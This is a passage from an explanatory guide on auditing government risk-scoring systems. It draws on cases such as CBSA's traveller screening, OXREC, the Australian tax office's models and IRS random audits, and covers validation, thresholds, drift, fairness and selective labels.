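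Staff now assess the risk without OXREC, with safeguards such as a second reader. The service intends to use the tool again after it has checked all the software and made the other improvements. On 16 February 2026 the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, listed the tool as "in development" and its Dutch validation as under way again. OXREC still appears to be out of use. By early December 2026, no announcement of a restart had been found, nor had the progress report that the government expected to send parliament in the autumn.

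The government is right that nobody can establish whether the faults changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct a person's judgement afterwards. But the service could still recalculate the old scores. Many of the original answers probably still exist, since the inspectors suggested retraining the model on data collected since 2018. With those answers, the service could correct the three software faults and list everyone whose category changes. It could then reread their files, starting with those of people still in prison or under supervision. It could not correct for serious mental illness, which staff were never able to enter.

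### Information that officers find themselves

Officers can add information during a review, and tests of the system's data do not cover it. In a 2017 study of 90 referral files, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found social media or other open-source material in about a third of the files. The files with social media material contained no record of steps to verify its accuracy. Canadian law requires an agency to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it uses for decisions such as referrals is "as accurate, up-to-date and complete as possible".

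Officers may have checked the social media material without making a note, but an auditor cannot count unrecorded checks. The risk of error is considerable because an account may belong to someone with the same name, a post may be years old, and a stranger may mistake a joke for a threat. The officer should record what connects the account to the traveller, when the post appeared and which part of it affected the decision. An auditor can then give a colleague the traveller's details and see whether the colleague independently finds the same account.

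Some files also contained tax records or social media material about other people at the traveller's address. A shared address is weak evidence of whether someone is a security risk, and a later reader could easily mistake a relative's income or opinions for the traveller's. Officers had sometimes added printouts of entire social media pages, with photographs of spouses, children or friends. Keeping everything makes the file harder to check and exposes private information about people whom nobody suspects. A dated copy of the relevant post and a note of how the officer verified it would be enough for an auditor.

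CBSA agreed to describe in its procedures how officers should confirm that information is accurate, current and complete. It had also stopped, on 29 May 2017, noting certain tax information in its targeting records. To test whether the new procedures work, an auditor would need to take a sample of recent files, including clearances, and repeat the officers' checks on the material that influenced each decision.

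## Which audit criteria change when a trained classifier replaces written rules?

Six criteria need a different test when a trained classifier replaces written rules. The person who writes a rule chooses each condition and can explain the choice, but a classifier may have thousands of weights that no person chose, and an auditor would learn very little by reading them. Much of the audit stays the same, because the agency still needs a legal basis and a defined violation, and officers still have to record what they did.

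| Criterion for a scenario | Counterpart for a classifier | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports each indicator | The training data and labels suit the purpose | What did staff record about the past cases, and why did they examine those cases? |
| Someone independent approved the rule | The model passed a test on cases it had not seen | Did the test cases resemble the ones officers now receive? |
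| Each parameter has a reason | The threshold has a reason | Who set it, and how many missed violations did they accept? |
| Staff review the rule periodically | Staff monitor the model for drift | How large a fall in performance would make someone act? |
| The matched conditions explain the flag | An explanation shows which inputs raised the score | Does the score change as the explanation implies? |
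| The agency can justify any protected characteristic in the rule | The agency can justify differences in errors between groups | Which differences did it measure, and which did it accept? |

In most of the examples below, the customs agency with the invented points score has replaced it with a classifier trained on past container examinations. The classifier scores each container from 0 to 100.

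### Training data and labels

A label is the recorded outcome that a classifier learns to predict, such as "contraband found". If staff recorded something broader, the model will predict that instead. Suppose the agency labelled an examination positive whenever it found any problem, and its 1,000 positives consist of 300 containers with contraband and 700 with faulty paperwork. The developers report that the model flags 80 percent of the positives. Those could be 630 of the paperwork cases and only 170, or 57 percent, of the contraband cases.

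An auditor can find this out by rereading a sample of the positive files and sorting them by what the examiners found. The problem could easily arise at the CBSA, because not every "resultant" examination finds a violation.

The auditor also needs to know why each past case was included in the training data. The Canada Border Services Agency distinguishes mandatory referrals to secondary inspection, which an officer has to make, from random ones and from selective ones, which depend on the officer's judgement. Travellers may also go there just to pay duty. If developers combine all these cases, the model may learn to recognise people who owe duty, or people whom officers already tended to suspect. Random referrals are the most useful for training because no one's suspicion affected who was chosen, but they contain few violations.

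### Validation on unseen cases

A manager who approves a written rule can read its conditions and object to any of them. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is validation, in which developers train the model on some past cases and check how well it scores the rest.

A test can greatly overstate a model's recall if the test cases are closely related to the training cases. Suppose the test set includes 100 containers with contraband, and 40 of them belong to one smuggling ring whose other shipments are in the training data. Because the ring's importer appears in both sets, the model flags 38 of the 40. It flags 24 of the other 60. Its recall in the test is 62 percent, but it is only 40 percent for smugglers who are not in the training data, and the agency most needs help detecting those. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping all of an importer's containers in the same set and testing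 the model on a later period than the one they trained it on.

Auditors should also ask how many versions of the classifier the developers tried. If they compared 50 versions on the same test cases and kept the best, some of its lead was probably luck. The final test should use cases that nobody has used before, and preferably someone other than the developers should run it.

### Choosing the threshold

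Suppose the agency handles 100,000 containers a year, about 500 of which hold contraband, and an officer needs 15 minutes to review each flag. The agency's tests suggest the following yearly results.

| Threshold | Containers flagged | Hours of review | Contraband containers flagged | Contraband containers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 300 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 350 | 150 |
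| 40 | 15,000 | 3,750 | 450 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 takes 750 more officer hours and flags another 150 containers with contraband, or five hours each. Lowering it again to 40 takes 2,750 more hours and flags another 100, or 27.5 hours each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the containers hold untaxed cigarettes or guns, and on what else the officers could do with the time. A data scientist can prepare the table, but a senior official responsible for both the workload and the missed violations should choose the threshold.

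The table's figures also depend on the agency finding the staff. If it has only 1,000 hours and lowers the threshold to 40 anyway, officers will have four minutes for each flag and may clear contraband they would have noticed in 15 minutes. The figures for missed containers are the hardest to obtain, because the agency must examine containers that the model did not flag.

A proper record of the threshold decision names the official who made it, the alternatives, the expected workload and missed cases, and the date for reconsidering it. The auditor compares this record with the threshold set in the software on several dates. For example, staff might have raised the threshold from 60 to 80 one summer to cope with vacancies. That may have been sensible, but the system flagged 43 percent fewer of the contraband containers while the change was in force, so somebody with authority should have approved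 it.

The agency has to choose the threshold again whenever developers retrain the model. A new version may give higher scores overall, so that a threshold of 60 flags 7,000 containers instead of 4,000.

### Monitoring for drift

A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because conditions have changed since its training. Written rules also go out of date, but anyone who reads one can notice that it refers to a port that has closed. To detect drift in a classifier, someone has to measure its accuracy over time.

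Staff can detect some changes, such as a new port opening or carriers starting to leave a field blank, by comparing this month's data with the training data. But if smugglers move their cocaine from tiles to furniture, the overall mix of cargo may look the same as before, and staff will learn that the scores have become less useful only from the results of examinations.

Examination results vary by chance. Suppose examiners find contraband in 30 of 100 flagged containers in one quarter and 20 of 100 in the next. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. With 400 examinations a quarter and the same two percentages, it would occur about one time in 1,000. The agency should therefore decide in advance how large a fall, over how many examinations, will lead to an investigation. Otherwise managers can dismiss every bad quarter as chance. The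 investigation has to consider causes other than the classifier, since new officers or hurried examinations could also lower the hit rate.

### Explaining a score

The old points score was easy to explain because anyone could see that a container had 40 points for port P and 25 for tiles. In a trained model, one input can affect the score much more when another is present. Suppose an ordinary container scores 10. Coming from port P raises the score to 20, a new importer raises it to 15, and both together raise it to 70.

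Developers often use Shapley values to divide the change in a score among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Port P adds 10 points if it is added first and 55 if it is added second, an average of 32.5. The new importer adds 5 points if first and 50 if second, an average of 27.5. The two values add up to 60, the full rise in the score from 10 to 70.

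Suppose the officer then discovers that the registration date is wrong and the importer is eight years old. The officer might subtract 27.5 from 70 and conclude that the container should still score 42.5, but the correct score is 20. The explanation was mathematically sound, but it didn't show that the high score depended on the combination. It would have been more useful to tell the officer that the score falls to 20 if the importer is not new.

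Auditors can test an explanation of a score by changing one input at a time, rerunning the model and comparing the new score with what a reasonable officer would have expected from the explanation. They should review the officer's reasons separately, because an explanation can accurately describe how the model gave a container a score of 70 without showing that the container should be examined. An officer who only copies the explanation into the file has not added a reason.

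### Testing for fairness

An auditor can check whether a written rule uses nationality by reading it. Leaving nationality out of a classifier offers much less protection, because the model may produce a similar effect by combining the route, the type of identity document and the country where someone registered their car. The auditor therefore has to compare the classifier's results for different groups, and the outcome of that comparison depends on which measure the auditor uses.

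Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 travellers from group A, of whom 200 carry contraband, and 10,000 from group B, of whom 100 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Carriers among them | 120 | 60 |
| Share of flagged travellers who are carriers | 30% | 30% |
| Share of carriers flagged (recall) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of innocent travellers flagged | 2.9% | 1.4% |

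A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and carriers in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. But an innocent person in group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

Better programming would not remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of a group who are carriers, *r* is recall and *v* is the share of flagged travellers who are carriers, then the share of innocent travellers flagged is *r* × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). When *r* and *v* are the same for both groups, the share of innocent travellers flagged must be higher in the group with the higher *p*, unless the model flags no innocent people. The agency could use a different threshold for each group, but then *r* or *v* would differ between the groups, and treating people differently by group needs its own legal justification.

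The agency must decide which difference it is prepared to defend, and record that decision as it does for the threshold. It should also be cautious about *p*, because uneven past searches may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

### What auditors found in Australia

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) shows that a large, experienced agency can lack much of this evidence. In May 2024 the tax office had 43 of its own models in production. Its data ethics framework required an assessment of each, but by August 2024 it had not completed the assessments for 74 percent of them, or about 32.

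The auditors examined in more detail 14 models that the tax office had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. Staff had largely defined the problem each model was meant to solve. But they had no common procedure for designing, testing or approving models, so they checked data suitability and tested results differently from model to model. The auditors found no evidence that anyone continued to monitor and report on the performance of any of the 14 models after deployment.

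The audit also covered the tax office's models for work-related expenses, which are job costs that employees can deduct from their taxable income. The tax office had assessed two potential biases in these models, but its assessment of ethical, privacy and legal questions had gaps, and there was too little evidence that it had considered whether the data were fit for purpose. It also lacked documentation on reproducibility, meaning whether someone else could rebuild the models and get the same results. An auditor needs that documentation to recalculate a classifier's scores.

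Unlike the 14 recent models, the work-related expenses models had received some monitoring. However, the regular reports did not include baselines from before the tax office introduced the models, so managers could not tell how much the models had contributed to the hit rate. For example, if staff correct 12 percent of the claims a model flags, the model has contributed little if they used to correct 11 percent of the claims they chose themselves, but a lot if they used to correct 4 percent.

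The audit examined governance, so its findings do not show that the models were inaccurate or unfair. Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh wrote in the foreword that the office would keep this focus while it develops the ability to test AI tools more technically. Governance is a reasonable place to start, because an agency needs to know if it is failing to monitor its models, however good they are. But a taxpayer cannot learn from this audit whether a model wrongly singles out people in certain jobs.

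The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. It was already working on a common approach to monitoring its models, due by December 2026, which the Australian National Audit Office treated as a project under way, not a completed control. In a follow-up, auditors should do more than ask to see the new framework. They could choose several of the 14 models and request a year of performance figures and any decisions managers made because of them.

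### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found that the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. It wrote one in consultation with government organisations and then used it to audit nine algorithms. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the requirements.

The police used the Criminality Anticipation System to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but did not check it for bias. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to assess passport photographs but could not independently verify that it judged their quality correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Both that office and the justice ministry's migration directorate had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.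 An agency that buys a classifier should therefore secure the right to test it in the contract, since its auditors may otherwise have only the supplier's claims to rely on.

Three other organisations, which handled housing benefits, business support and state pensions, had weak general IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This matters for both written rules and classifiers, because validating either is of little use if someone can change its threshold or inputs unnoticed.

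The auditors chose algorithms that carried high risks and had a large effect on people or businesses, so the two-thirds failure rate is not a reliable estimate for Dutch government as a whole. The nine algorithms also included simple ones, such as a program that finds the right address for a traffic fine. To pass, an algorithm had to meet basic requirements, a lower standard than showing that a model predicts well.

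The Netherlands Court of Audit did not assume that switching off an algorithm is safe. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who recommends suspending a classifier should say how the agency will choose cases in the meantime.

### Standards and laws an auditor can use

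Auditors do not have to invent all their criteria, but the available standards differ in what they cover and when they apply.

| Source | Covers written rules? | Main use to the auditor | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards | Yes, like any other activity | How to plan, support and report an audit | In effect since January 2025 |
| Dutch audit framework | Yes | Basic requirements to test against | 2021 |
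| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | An impact assessment to check against practice | Introduced in 2019 |
| EU AI Act | Not if people alone define the rules | Legal duties for high-risk systems | Adopted in 2024, with duties phased in |

The institute's standards contain no tests for particular kinds of system. Auditors can use the institute's AI auditing framework as advice, but the Dutch framework is more directly useful for testing a particular system.

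Canada's directive requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of their automated decision systems. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) for its Export Compliance Dashboard covers a tool that compares export declarations with historical records and gives shipments a probability of non-compliance. The agency also published an assessment of its revenue system, which uses established rules to report suspicious transactions. A Canadian system that uses written rules is therefore already subject to the directive, but replacing those rules with a classifier should change the answers in the assessment.

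Such an assessment contains promises that an auditor can test. The Canada Border Services Agency, for example, promised in its public notice on the dashboard not to use the tool to target individuals. The auditor could check the search logs for officers who entered a person's name or used the score to open a file on someone. But an assessment made mainly before deployment cannot show how a model performs two years later.

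Replacing written rules with a classifier can bring a system under the EU AI Act, whose definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Many AI systems that assess risks for border control, policing or public benefits count as high-risk under the act. Their providers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and logging, and must design the systems to allow effective human oversight. Agencies that use the systems must monitor them and keep the logs.

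The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance. A European auditor must therefore confirm which date applies to the system before reporting a gap as a breach. Before that date, the auditor can still report the gap as a weakness if the agency has no other way of knowing that its model works.

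Public registers can help auditors decide what to examine. Canada launched its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed its entries for all 409 systems and found that they describe technical capabilities but largely leave out how staff use their discretion, what training they need and how they deal with uncertainty. The researchers coded the entries themselves, without a score for how consistently they did so, and did not inspect the systems. Agencies may well have the missing information on file.

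The Australian auditors recommended that each agency keep an inventory that includes a system's risk, performance and role in decisions. An internal auditor needs these details to choose among 40 models. A public register can be incomplete by design; Canada's excludes AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

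### The Traveller Compliance Indicator

CBSA is extending the Traveller Compliance Indicator, a predictive tool that scores people, from six pilot sites to every land crossing. The agency developed it from five years of its own traveller data, according to *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025), an article on a news site run by an immigration law firm. The inputs include a person's travel history, means of transport, identity document and vehicle details, and whether the person is travelling alone. The tool produces a compliance score and a flag, and the officer decides whether to refer the traveller.

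That description leaves an auditor with questions under every row of the table at the start of this section. The pilot began in 2023, so unless the agency used older records or has since retrained the model, the training data probably include the unusual travel patterns of the pandemic. It is also unclear what counted as compliance. Many travellers in the data will have driven through without being examined, and if developers labelled them all compliant, some of the labels used to train the model were guesses.

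The travel history needs a separate check. If it includes past examinations, a traveller whom an officer once searched without finding anything might get a worse score on the next trip and be searched again. According to Moosapeta, CBSA acknowledged in a report to the Treasury Board that acting on an inaccurate recommendation could have longer-term effects. An auditor could test whether a fruitless search worsens a traveller's score by adding one to some test records and recalculating their scores.

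Neither Moosapeta nor CP24 gives a threshold or an error rate. The agency's spokesperson told CP24 that the indicator should reduce the number of referrals that find nothing, and gave figures showing that secondary examinations had mostly held steady or fallen over the previous year. Those figures are weak evidence of the tool's effect, since a drop in border crossings would also hold examinations down.

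Reducing fruitless referrals is worthwhile, but it is an incomplete test of the indicator because officers may also find fewer violations. Suppose that without the indicator, officers refer 30 of every 1,000 travellers and find five violations. With it, they refer 20 and find four. Fruitless referrals fall from 25 to 16 and the hit rate rises from 17 to 20 percent, but officers find one fewer violation per 1,000 travellers. Managers might reasonably accept the missed violation in exchange for fewer fruitless referrals, but they should know that they are making that trade.

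The useful test of the Canada Border Services Agency's indicator is to compare officers who have the score with similar officers who do not. Showing that the indicator beats random selection would not be enough. In the three latest years in its 2026–27 plan, the agency found violations in travellers' goods 13.7 to 17.3 times as often in selective examinations as in random ones. Only six crossings had the indicator, so officers must have achieved most of this without it.

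The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) told CP24 that it planned to monitor the tool's performance across equity groups. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who studies responsible AI, doubted that the agency could do this effectively by itself and called for independent scrutiny. The CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, which examined how border processing affects different groups, reported that limited data and poorly integrated systems prevented some assessments. Under its latest plan, the agency may collect personal details beyond what the law requires only if travellers volunteer them, although its existing data would allow some monitoring by gender and diversity. An auditor would want to know which groups the agency can measure now, and whether it has measured them at the six pilot crossings.

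The indicator's inputs may soon change. CBSA is replacing several decades-old systems at highway and ferry crossings with a new one that includes data analytics. If the indicator draws on any of the old systems, the agency should repeat its validation after the switch, because even a small difference in how the new system codes a vehicle or document could alter the scores. CBSA expects ongoing development and maintenance to cost about $700,000 a year, after $15.3 million to build the tool, and an auditor could ask how much of the annual amount pays for monitoring.

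During the roll-out, CBSA could collect the best evidence by choosing at random which crossings get the indicator first, or by switching it on for a random half of shifts, and then comparing the violations found, the fruitless referrals and the effects on different groups. Crossings can be compared this way only until late 2027, when CBSA expects all of them to have the indicator.

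## How can an audit estimate what the system misses?

An agency learns the outcomes only of cases it examines, and it chooses most of those cases using the score and its officers' judgment. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses an example closer to risk scoring, a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome of a call becomes known only if a worker screens the call in.

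A classifier trained on such outcomes estimates the probability of a violation among examined cases, but the agency wants to know the probability among all cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) writes the agency's target as P(Y = 1 | X), where Y = 1 means a violation and X is the recorded facts, and the classifier's estimate as P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that somebody decided to examine the case. Suppose 1,000 travellers paid cash and ten of them were smuggling. Officers examined only the 20 who also gave evasive answers, and caught eight smugglers. If the data do not record the evasive answers, the model will estimate that 40 percent of cash payers smuggle, when the true figure is 1 percent.

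### How past choices return to the score

Retraining can make this worse because the results of uneven examinations seem to justify the uneven split, as they did for the invented traveller groups A and B. Suppose one container in 100 holds contraband at each of two ports, P and Q, but last year examiners happened to find six such containers at P and four at Q. If the agency divides this year's 1,000 examinations in the same proportion, examiners will on average find six and four again. If it carries out all 1,000 at P, they will on average find ten there and none at Q, and the next model's training data will contain no basis for flagging containers at Q.

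Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that predictive policing can send officers to areas out of proportion to their crime rates, even when officers accurately record whatever they find. In their model, one officer patrols two areas. The chance of visiting an area each day depends on its share of the recorded incidents, and anything the officer finds is added to the record. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and luck. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The paper also describes an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac, in which the policing software PredPol repeatedly sent officers to the same parts of Oakland to look for drug crime.

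The proof assumes that the system records only incidents. An agency that also records examinations that find nothing can calculate finds per examination, which would be 1 percent at each port in the two-port example. But this works only if the agency keeps examining containers from both ports. Ensign and colleagues also showed that adjusting the inputs can prevent the loop. An auditor can look for a loop by comparing successive versions of a model. If port P's share of the flags grows with each retraining while its finds per examination stay level, the model's own past flags are probably causing the increase.

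### A worked estimate

To estimate what the system misses, an agency has to select some cases for examination without relying on the score or an officer's judgment. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 cases in a year. The system flags 2,000, officers refer 500 of them, and examiners find 100 violations. The agency then takes two baseline samples, one of 300 from the 1,500 flagged cases that officers cleared and one of 1,000 from the 98,000 cases that the system did not flag.

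| Group | Cases | Examined | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and referred | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and cleared | 1,500 | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 490 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,800 | 111 | 620 |

The agency examined one in five of the cleared flags, so each violation it found there counts as five in the estimate. Each violation it found among the unflagged cases counts as 98.

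The hit rate is 100 out of 500, or 20 percent, but the system and officers together catch only 100 of an estimated 620 violations, a recall of 16 percent. The score alone catches 130 of the 620, or 21 percent, because it also flags 30 violations that officers clear. Officers keep the flag on 100 of those 130, or 77 percent.

Managers can use these figures to see where violations are being missed. About 490 of the 520 missed violations never reached an officer, so officers who made no mistakes would have caught only 130 violations instead of 100. The score is still useful, since 6.5 percent of flagged cases are violations, compared with 0.5 percent of unflagged cases. But most violations are among the 98,000 cases it does not flag.

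These estimates are rough because they depend on so few violations. Finding five in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases gives a 95 percent range of about 160 to 1,140 violations among all unflagged cases. That uncertainty alone puts the chain's recall between about 8 and 35 percent. If the agency examined 4,000 unflagged cases and found 20 violations, the recall range would narrow to between 11 and 23 percent. The sample of 300 cleared cases contained six violations, so officers cleared between 11 and 65 violations in total and kept between 61 and 90 percent of those the system flagged.

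Even if the sample of 1,000 unflagged cases had contained no violations, the other 97,000 could have contained almost 300.

### The missing rows in the Canadian air data

CBSA could not have filled in the lower rows of such a table for its air passengers. NSIRA reported that about a quarter of referrals led to a "resultant" examination on average, whether they came from a scenario or from an officer's own selection. The rates for individual scenarios in its sample ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent. Officers referred 15 percent of the passengers they assessed in 2019–20, so roughly 4 percent of assessed passengers would have had a resultant examination.

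Those figures cover only people CBSA referred. The agency kept no results from random referrals and did not track cases where it had not targeted a passenger but later discovered a violation by other means. Without a baseline, the wide range of hit rates is hard to interpret. A scenario with a 4.8 percent hit rate might be excellent if random examinations find that violation in one passenger in 10,000, and one with a much higher rate might add little if the violation is common.

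The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) accepted a recommendation from the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency to collect data on a baseline group. It has the legal power to do so, because it may refer travellers at random, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted in 2017. It also has the ability, since its departmental plan already compares random with selective examinations of travellers' goods. Like CBSA, the Dutch police lack outcome data, because they did not track most hits from their iTrechter system.

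### What counts as a result

A baseline comparison is only as reliable as its definition of success. For example, CBSA's "resultant" examinations include some that confirmed no violation and some that found a different problem from the one suspected.

The 50.9 percent result rate that CBSA reported for national security in 2017 was just as broad, because it counted interim outcomes such as further investigation of a file or a request for information from a partner agency. This measure is partly circular, since a referral can count as a success merely by making someone else suspicious. The Privacy Commissioner recommended measuring final outcomes related to national security. CBSA replied that it would include measures aligned with national security but continue to record both direct and indirect results.

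CBSA has a point, because it enforces many laws and an unexpected seizure is a real gain. But such a seizure does not show that the scenario's indicators predict what its author expected them to predict. Suppose officers refer 100 passengers for suspected drug smuggling and record 25 results: six finds of drugs, nine of undeclared goods, four immigration problems and six pieces of intelligence. The hit rate is 25 percent for any result, 19 percent for any confirmed violation and 6 percent for drugs.

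A broad definition can also make a scenario look worse than it is. If random examinations produce any result 8 percent of the time but find drugs only 0.1 percent of the time, the scenario is about three times as good as chance by the broad measure and 60 times as good by the narrow one. The auditor should therefore ask staff to record what the officer suspected, what the examiner found and whether the finding is final, and to use the same codes for random examinations.

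### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the kind of baseline sample that CBSA lacks. Its National Research Program has examined randomly chosen tax returns since tax year 2001, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. Traditionally, the IRS sorted returns into groups by features such as income and self-employment, then drew a random sample from each group. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time.

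The random sample also keeps the score from being trained on cases it helped select. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS trains the Discriminant Function, its established score for selecting returns, on random audits rather than on its ordinary audits, which target returns that already look risky.

The agency's newer models also avoid the loop, because they look for unusual relationships between the entries on current returns and do not learn from past examinations. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, thought this wasted useful evidence. Its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends using examination results to refine the models. For example, the IRS could stop a model from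 suggesting issues that never lead to an adjustment, and add issues that examiners keep finding on their own.

The second suggestion would reveal some of what the model misses. The first is risky because examiners will seldom look at an issue once the model stops suggesting it. If the issue becomes a problem again, the ordinary results will not show it, but random audits would. The IRS agreed to use the results, subject to staffing and new government guidance.

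TIGTA also found that the IRS could not readily show whether its models worked better than earlier methods. In a pilot of a new model for selecting individual returns, the tax assessed per hour of examination went up, but so did the share of audits that resulted in no change. Whether the new model is an improvement depends on how much weight the IRS gives to the burden on compliant taxpayers.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure what the agency misses. They used data from random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustment did well on revenue but gave a substantially biased estimate of misreporting in the whole population. Including a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but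 did not guarantee that it was gone. Their own method gives riskier returns a higher, known chance of selection and then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. This removes the bias, but the estimate varies more from sample to sample.

An agency can use the same idea to find more violations with a baseline sample. Suppose that 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged cases in the worked example score just below the threshold and contain 240 violations, while the other 90,000 contain 250. A simple random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about five violations. If the agency instead examined 500 randomly chosen cases from each group, it would find about 16. Weighting the results by group size would then give an estimate of the total about as precise as one from the simple random sample.

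Even a random audit finds only what the examiner notices. The IRS therefore compares the results of different examiners to estimate how much they miss. According to GAO, adjusting for this raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half the estimate comes from this statistical adjustment, and the IRS had not investigated the reasons for it. In one pilot, two groups of examiners reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues. The IRS has since told GAO that it is developing a new method.

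Imperfect examinations would change the worked example considerably. If examiners found every violation among the referrals but only half of those in the random samples, the true counts would be 60 violations among the cleared flags and 980 among the unflagged cases. The chain's recall would be 9 percent, not 16. An examiner who knows that a case was chosen at random may look less carefully, so the agency should hide the reason for selection from examiners where it can.

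### Sampling just below the threshold

Banks face a similar problem with software that flags possible money laundering. *AML Model Validation Requirements*, a page by the software vendor Sphinx, describes a common test. The bank lowers the alert threshold, reruns past transactions and has someone review a sample of the extra alerts. If many of them look suspicious, the original threshold is too high.

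Regulators expect testing but leave much of the method to the bank. According to *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021), New York requires tests both before and after a bank puts its monitoring programme into use, and these must cover, where relevant, the logic of the detection scenarios and the programme's output. At the federal level, the consultancy K2 Integrity summarises a 2021 statement by US regulators as calling for periodic review and testing of thresholds. The Federal Reserve pointed out in a letter that the statement does not require any specific framework for managing model risk.

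The test takes few resources and covers the cases that a small change in the threshold would affect. In the example above, sampling the 8,000 cases just below the threshold would show that about 3 percent are violations, which might justify flagging more of them. But it would reveal nothing about the 250 violations among the other 90,000 cases. Smugglers who use a method the score was never built to recognise are likely to be there.

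The method also does not transfer perfectly from banks to customs agencies. A bank can review old transactions, but a customs agency has to draw its sample before the goods leave the port. A bank's reviewer usually decides only whether a transaction looks suspicious, while a customs agency that wants ground truth has to examine the goods.

### Correcting the figures without new examinations

Doctors encountered the problem of selective labels long before machine learning researchers did. If only patients with a worrying test result have a biopsy, a study of the biopsied patients will give a wrong estimate of the test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the analysis of this "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

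The usual correction is to calculate the share of verified cases that were positive for each combination of recorded facts, and assume that the same share holds among unverified cases with those facts. This works if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to verify was unrelated to the true outcome.

Officers' decisions are likely to violate that assumption. In the worked example, 20 percent of referred flags were violations. Applying that rate to the 1,500 cleared flags gives 300 missed violations, but the estimate from the random sample is 30. The correction is too high by a factor of ten because officers noticed differences between guilty and innocent cases that the analyst had no record of. Better records of officers' reasons would help. Without them, the correction becomes less accurate as officers get better at their job.

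The correction also needs some examined cases of every kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only when both conditions hold, and otherwise reports a range. With no random samples and no further assumptions, the chain's recall in the worked example could be anything from 0.1 to 100 percent, because the 99,500 unexamined cases might all be violations or all be innocent.

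*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes trusting experts wherever they consistently agree that a case is harmless. An audit that did this would assume the officers' shared judgment is correct instead of testing it, and officers who share a blind spot will also agree with each other. The method may still be sensible for training a model when nothing better is available.

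### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Some officers refer more flags than others, which gives the auditor outcomes for cases that a more lenient colleague would have cleared. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 5,000 flags to a group of strict officers and 5,000 to a group of lenient ones. Examiners find 300 violations among the 2,000 flags the strict officers refer, and 240 among the 1,000 the lenient officers refer.

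Because the agency assigned the flags at random, those given to the lenient officers probably also included at least 300 violations. The lenient officers must therefore have cleared about 60 or more of them, though chance could put the gap between the groups anywhere from about 15 to 105. The auditor can make this estimate without ordering extra examinations.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare people with a model. In the customs example, the auditor would rank the strict officers' 2,000 referrals by score and keep the top 1,000. If those contained 270 violations, using the score to narrow the strict officers' referrals would have found more violations than the lenient officers did, since they found 240 with the same number of referrals.

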